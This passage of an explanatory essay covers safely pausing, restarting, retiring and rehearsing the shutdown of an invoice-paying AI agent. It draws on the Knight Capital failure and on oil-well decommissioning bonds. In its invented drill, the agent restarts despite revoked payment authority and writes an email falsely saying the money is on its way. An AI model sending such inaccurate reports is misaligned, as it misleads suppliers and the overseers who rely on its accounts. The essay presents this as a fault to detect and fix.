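The unused permission is probably the most dangerous gap, because the newcomer has no reason to look for it. A log may also include the model's explanation of each step, but not why the employee set up the agent as they did. Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* describes the same problem with code. If nobody else understands a departing developer's design decisions, the code becomes a burden for the people who inherit it.

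Written records help only if people can find them. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports on interviews with ten people at a national space research centre. Six said that developers often joined and left, taking knowledge of past failures with them. The developers' written records were scattered across several platforms, so others often overlooked them. But one interviewee had used colleagues' notes on past problems and said they saved a lot of time. For the invoice agent, one page linked from the register would be more useful than a complete history split across four places.

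The note is less reliable than the logs in that it describes what the employee believes the agent does, and the employee may not have looked closely for months. The newcomer should pick ten recent payments from the bank's records and check that the note explains each one.

### Why an agent should not simply resume

Suppose the employee returns after three weeks in hospital and renews the bank authorisation. At the next full hour the agent starts up, finds 420 unpaid invoices worth 84,000 euros and begins paying them.

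By then the director may have withdrawn some approvals, and the office manager may have paid the most urgent invoices by hand. Suppliers tired of waiting may also have sent their invoices again under new numbers, so the agent could pay the same bill twice.

The bank's limit of 6,000 euros a day prevents the agent from releasing the whole backlog at once. The limit allows about 30 average payments a day, and 20 of those go to new invoices, so the backlog would take six weeks to clear at ten payments a day. To speed this up, somebody will suggest lifting the limit for a day or two, just when the firm knows least about the condition of its agent.

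In 2012, reactivated software badly damaged the brokerage Knight Capital. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, and Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

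In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market however many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

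From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have served as a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight's staff looked for the cause of the fault while the program was still trading. They made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

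Power Peg was ordinary code, and Knight's staff were at their desks. The invoice firm would have less expertise available and an agent that is harder to predict, though its bank limit would keep the losses far smaller. In both cases, the main danger is that dormant software may rely on something that changed while it was off.

The firm can restart its agent in seven steps:

1. Keep the bank authorisation withdrawn and cancel the saved schedule, so that the agent can't start before anyone is ready.
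2. List what has changed since it stopped, including its model, its software packages, the firm's staff, its suppliers and its open orders.
3. Treat every earlier approval as expired, and ask whoever has the authority now to renew it.
4. Sort the backlog by hand against the bank's records. Remove anything that somebody has paid or cancelled, and have a person pay what is overdue.
5. Run the agent for a day without permission to pay, and compare the payments it proposes with the ones a person would make.
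6. Decide who will stop the agent and what will make them do it, such as any payment to an unconfirmed account.
7. Restore its permission to pay under a low limit, perhaps 1,000 euros a day, and raise the limit after a week of fully checked payments.

The trial day in step five should include a duplicate invoice and a changed account number, because an ordinary day may contain neither. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this didn't reveal the missed server because the orders that triggered the fault only began on 1 August.

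The most likely mistake is to skip straight to step seven because suppliers are complaining. Paying the overdue bills by hand removes most of that pressure. If the agent misbehaves after the restart, the office manager should withdraw the authorisation before anyone looks for the cause.

### Retiring the agent

Retirement has to remove an agent's ability to act, as well as end its use. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years before the accident. A finished agent hibernating on a hosting platform with its schedule and keys intact could also act unexpectedly.

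The order of the steps matters because each one makes the next safer:

1. **Notify the people who depend on it.** Suppliers and colleagues need a date and the name of a person to contact. Explicit notice helps users of abandoned software to respond, as Miller (2026), in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software*, found.
2. **Stop new work.** Until the agent stops accepting invoices, its list of commitments keeps growing.
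3. **Settle its commitments.** A person pays, disputes or returns every open invoice. This comes before the credentials go, because the person may need the agent's accounts to see what it has promised.
4. **Revoke its credentials.** Start with those that can move money, and test that each old key now fails.
5. **Keep its names registered.** Otherwise a stranger could take them over.
6. **Preserve its records, then delete it.** Copy the logs, instructions and memory files to storage that the firm controls, and open the copy to make sure it works. Only then delete the schedule and the agent.

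If the agent is doing harm, or someone may have stolen one of its keys, the firm should immediately revoke the credentials that can move money and then return to the first step.

Deleting the agent first is a mistake, because it destroys the list of what the agent had promised and the evidence of what it did. Somebody should also keep the agent's mailbox open and read it for about a year, because late invoices and complaints would otherwise bounce.

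### Paying for retirement in advance

Retiring an agent takes work after the agent has stopped being useful, so people put it off. Oil and gas companies have the same reason to delay plugging their exhausted wells, so on US federal land they must post a bond before they drill. If a company fails to plug its wells and restore the land, the government can use the bond to pay for the work.

In practice the bonds cover only a small part of the cost. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly below the average ten years earlier. It judged that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells were probably too small to pay for restoring all the wells they covered. WORC's *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM’s Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates*, a campaign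 group's statement, cites the government's estimate that plugging a well costs between $35,000 and $200,000. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reports a similar shortfall at sea.

| Wells | Bonds held | Estimated cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On federal land, 2018 | $2,122 per well | $35,000 to $200,000 per well | 1% to 6% |
| Offshore, June 2023 | About $3.5 billion | $40 billion to $70 billion | 5% to 9% |

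The bonds for wells on land were small largely because most companies posted only the legal minimum, which was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease or $25,000 for all its wells in a state. The government had not adjusted these minimums for inflation since the 1950s and 1960s. In 2024 it raised them to $150,000 and $500,000. The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposes restoring the old amounts because small companies struggle to obtain larger bonds. The bureau acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken companies' incentive to clean up, but says it can manage the risk by reviewing every bond at least once every five years.

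The government is also reconsidering a 2024 rule for offshore wells. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* reports that the rule required about $6.9 billion in bonds. Together with the existing $3.5 billion, those bonds would have covered at most 26% of the estimated cost.

A low bond doesn't mean that taxpayers will pay the whole difference. The consultancy Opportune (2026) argues that they have rarely had to pay for offshore wells, because previous owners remain liable when the current owner fails. This is a fair reason not to read the table as a forecast of public losses. But previous owners can also go bankrupt, and their liability doesn't ensure that the work is done on time. GAO found more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico overdue for decommissioning in June 2023.

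An agent usually has no previous owner to fall back on, but retiring one is cheap. If the work takes two working days at 40 euros an hour, the invoice firm needs 640 euros per agent, or 12,800 euros for 20 agents. It could budget for this when it sets up each agent. A deposit makes more sense when the agent's owner might disappear. For example, a company that relies on an agent run by a small supplier could hold back part of the fee until the supplier has handed over the records and cancelled the keys.

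The example of the wells suggests that a deposit should match the actual cost of retiring the agent, and that somebody should recalculate it whenever the agent gets new permissions. The deposit would pay for an orderly retirement but not for damage the agent had already done, which could cost far more.

### Rehearsing an absence

A firm can test its plan by making the operator unavailable and giving a colleague one hour to find the agent, understand it and stop it.

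At the invoice firm, the director picks a week for the exercise but doesn't tell the office manager which day. Before it starts, the firm's outside accountant gives the agent a one-euro test invoice payable to another of the firm's accounts, and sets the mail system to hold the agent's outgoing messages. The employee writes down the agent's purpose, permissions, commitments and faults, seals the page in an envelope and switches off their phone. The accountant observes, and can call off the exercise if something really goes wrong.

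| Task | Deadline | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it | 15 minutes | The office manager can say where the agent runs and which bank account it uses | The office manager has to ask the employee or the director |
| Understand it | 40 minutes | The office manager's notes match the sealed page | The notes omit a permission, commitment or fault that could cost money |
| Stop it | 60 minutes | At its next scheduled run the agent can neither pay nor send email | A payment goes out, or the agent produces a message |

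In this invented run, the accountant tells the office manager at 10:00 on a Tuesday that a supplier's money has gone to the wrong account and that nobody can reach the employee or the director. The office manager opens the register and finds the hosting company and the bank account by 10:12, which is a pass.

The hosting account requires a code from the employee's phone, so the office manager can't read the logs. By 10:38, the office manager has used bank statements and the shared mailbox to write down the agent's purpose, permissions, one known fault and three promised payments. The sealed page lists a fourth payment, which the employee had agreed to by phone, so the second task is failed.

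The office manager withdraws the payment authorisation at the bank at 10:43. The register's next instruction is to cancel the hourly schedule, but that also needs the code from the phone. The agent starts again at 11:00. The bank refuses the one-euro payment, but the agent has already written an email saying that the money is on its way, and the mail system holds the email. The third task also fails, although the money was safe after 43 minutes.

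The office manager had practised the same instructions without trouble on 2 November, because the employee was there to read out the code. The driver at Nantes made a similar mistake when he tested his hand brakes with the air brakes still on.

The firm can fix these faults in an afternoon by giving the office manager a separate login for the hosting account, adding promises made by phone to the handover note, and including suspension of the agent's mailbox in the stopping instructions. It should then repeat the exercise, if possible with a different colleague, since the office manager now knows where to look. After that, once a year is probably enough, unless the firm changes its bank, hosting company or deputy.

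An hour is a reasonable limit for this agent because the bank caps its payments at 6,000 euros a day. An hour would have been far too long for Knight, which lost about $10 million a minute while its program ran. A firm whose agent can do harm that quickly needs automatic limits, because no colleague could act fast enough.

The rehearsal can cause an accident if test material stays behind. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The accountant should delete the one-euro invoice and the held email before the agent regains its permission to pay.
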